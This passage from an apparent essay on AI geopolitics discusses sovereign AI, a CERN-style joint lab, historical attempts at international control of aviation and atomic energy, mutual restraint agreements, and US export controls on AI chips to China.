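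Schneier and Sanders warn against confusing sovereign AI with public AI. Technology companies often use the word "sovereign" to sell to governments, and taxpayers can end up financing a data centre that the public doesn't control. This could happen in Europe, where private partners are supposed to provide much of the money for the gigafactories. Sovereign AI spreads power among countries, but it could also give a government its own means of watching its citizens.

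### Joint projects and shared limits

Few allied countries could afford a frontier AI lab alone, so they might pool their money. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, however much it pays, and no single government can easily take the laboratory over. But CERN's yearly budget is less than 2% of what AI companies spend on developing models. Its discoveries also have little military use, so its members have less reason to fight over them than members of a shared AI lab would.

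Attempts to share dangerous technologies have gone badly. Chesterman, reviewing a history by Waqar Zaidi, describes plans from the 1920s to the 1940s to put aviation and then atomic energy under international control. Many early proposals for a global air force meant putting one country's planes under an international flag. An AI project in which the United States kept the only copy of the model would have much the same flaw. In 1946 the United States offered to hand atomic energy to an international authority but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Only more modest oversight of civil aviation and atomic energy survived.

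Countries could instead agree that none of them will race to build superintelligence. This would give each side some say over the other's most dangerous project without anyone sharing a model. Such an agreement could work if both sides prefer mutual restraint to winning and can check on each other. Most of today's useful AI could continue, though some future benefits would come later. The United States and China made a small start in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections.

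Such agreements may not last. The United States joined the nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and left it under a new president in 2018. A treaty approved by the Senate is only somewhat safer, since President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences on his own authority. Inspections give the other side some warning, because a government that means to cheat will usually expel the inspectors first.

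### Export controls on chips

A country can also try to keep AI away from those who would misuse it. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. Amodei considers such controls one of the most important things democracies can do. He argues that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in large numbers, and that powerful AI may arrive within those years. Without the chips, an autocracy would find it much harder to run AI for surveillance, propaganda and war, and democracies would have more time to build their own AI carefully.

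The controls haven't kept Chinese models far behind. Senators writing to the Commerce Department in November 2026 cited estimates of a six-to-nine-month lag, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). DeepSeek's own tests suggest that its best model was about two months behind, though an American government centre put the gap at eight months. But Amodei could still be right about what the controls prevent, because watching a billion people takes a huge number of chips as well as a good model.

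The main objection to American export controls on chips is that they make the American government the gatekeeper for everyone else. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they can't buy. It limits the computing power an overseas data centre may offer them without permission to the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. It also adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries that need licences, because officials think chips sold there might end up in China. A company in São Paulo may therefore need Washington's approval even if it has no Chinese customers. On 20 November, according to EconoTimes, Trump said his administration was keeping data centres out of other countries so that China couldn't take them.

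Washington has also applied the controls inconsistently. Under an arrangement made in December 2025, it takes 25% of Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to approved customers in China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A month later, the Commerce Department eased its licensing rules to match, as Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. The government now makes money from sales to the country it is trying to hold back, which is a poor basis for denying tools to autocracies. The shift also shows that the controls can change under the same president.

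Congress has tried to influence who can buy AI chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill described in Lawfare, would let Congress oversee exports of chips like the H200. An earlier bill would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. It passed the Senate, but Congress dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

More oversight by Congress would share the decision more widely within the United States, but Brazil and Singapore would still have no part in it. The Netherlands and Taiwan are in a better position to bargain because the controls depend on Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories. Their governments could demand guaranteed access to American AI, for themselves and for other democracies, in return for enforcing the controls.
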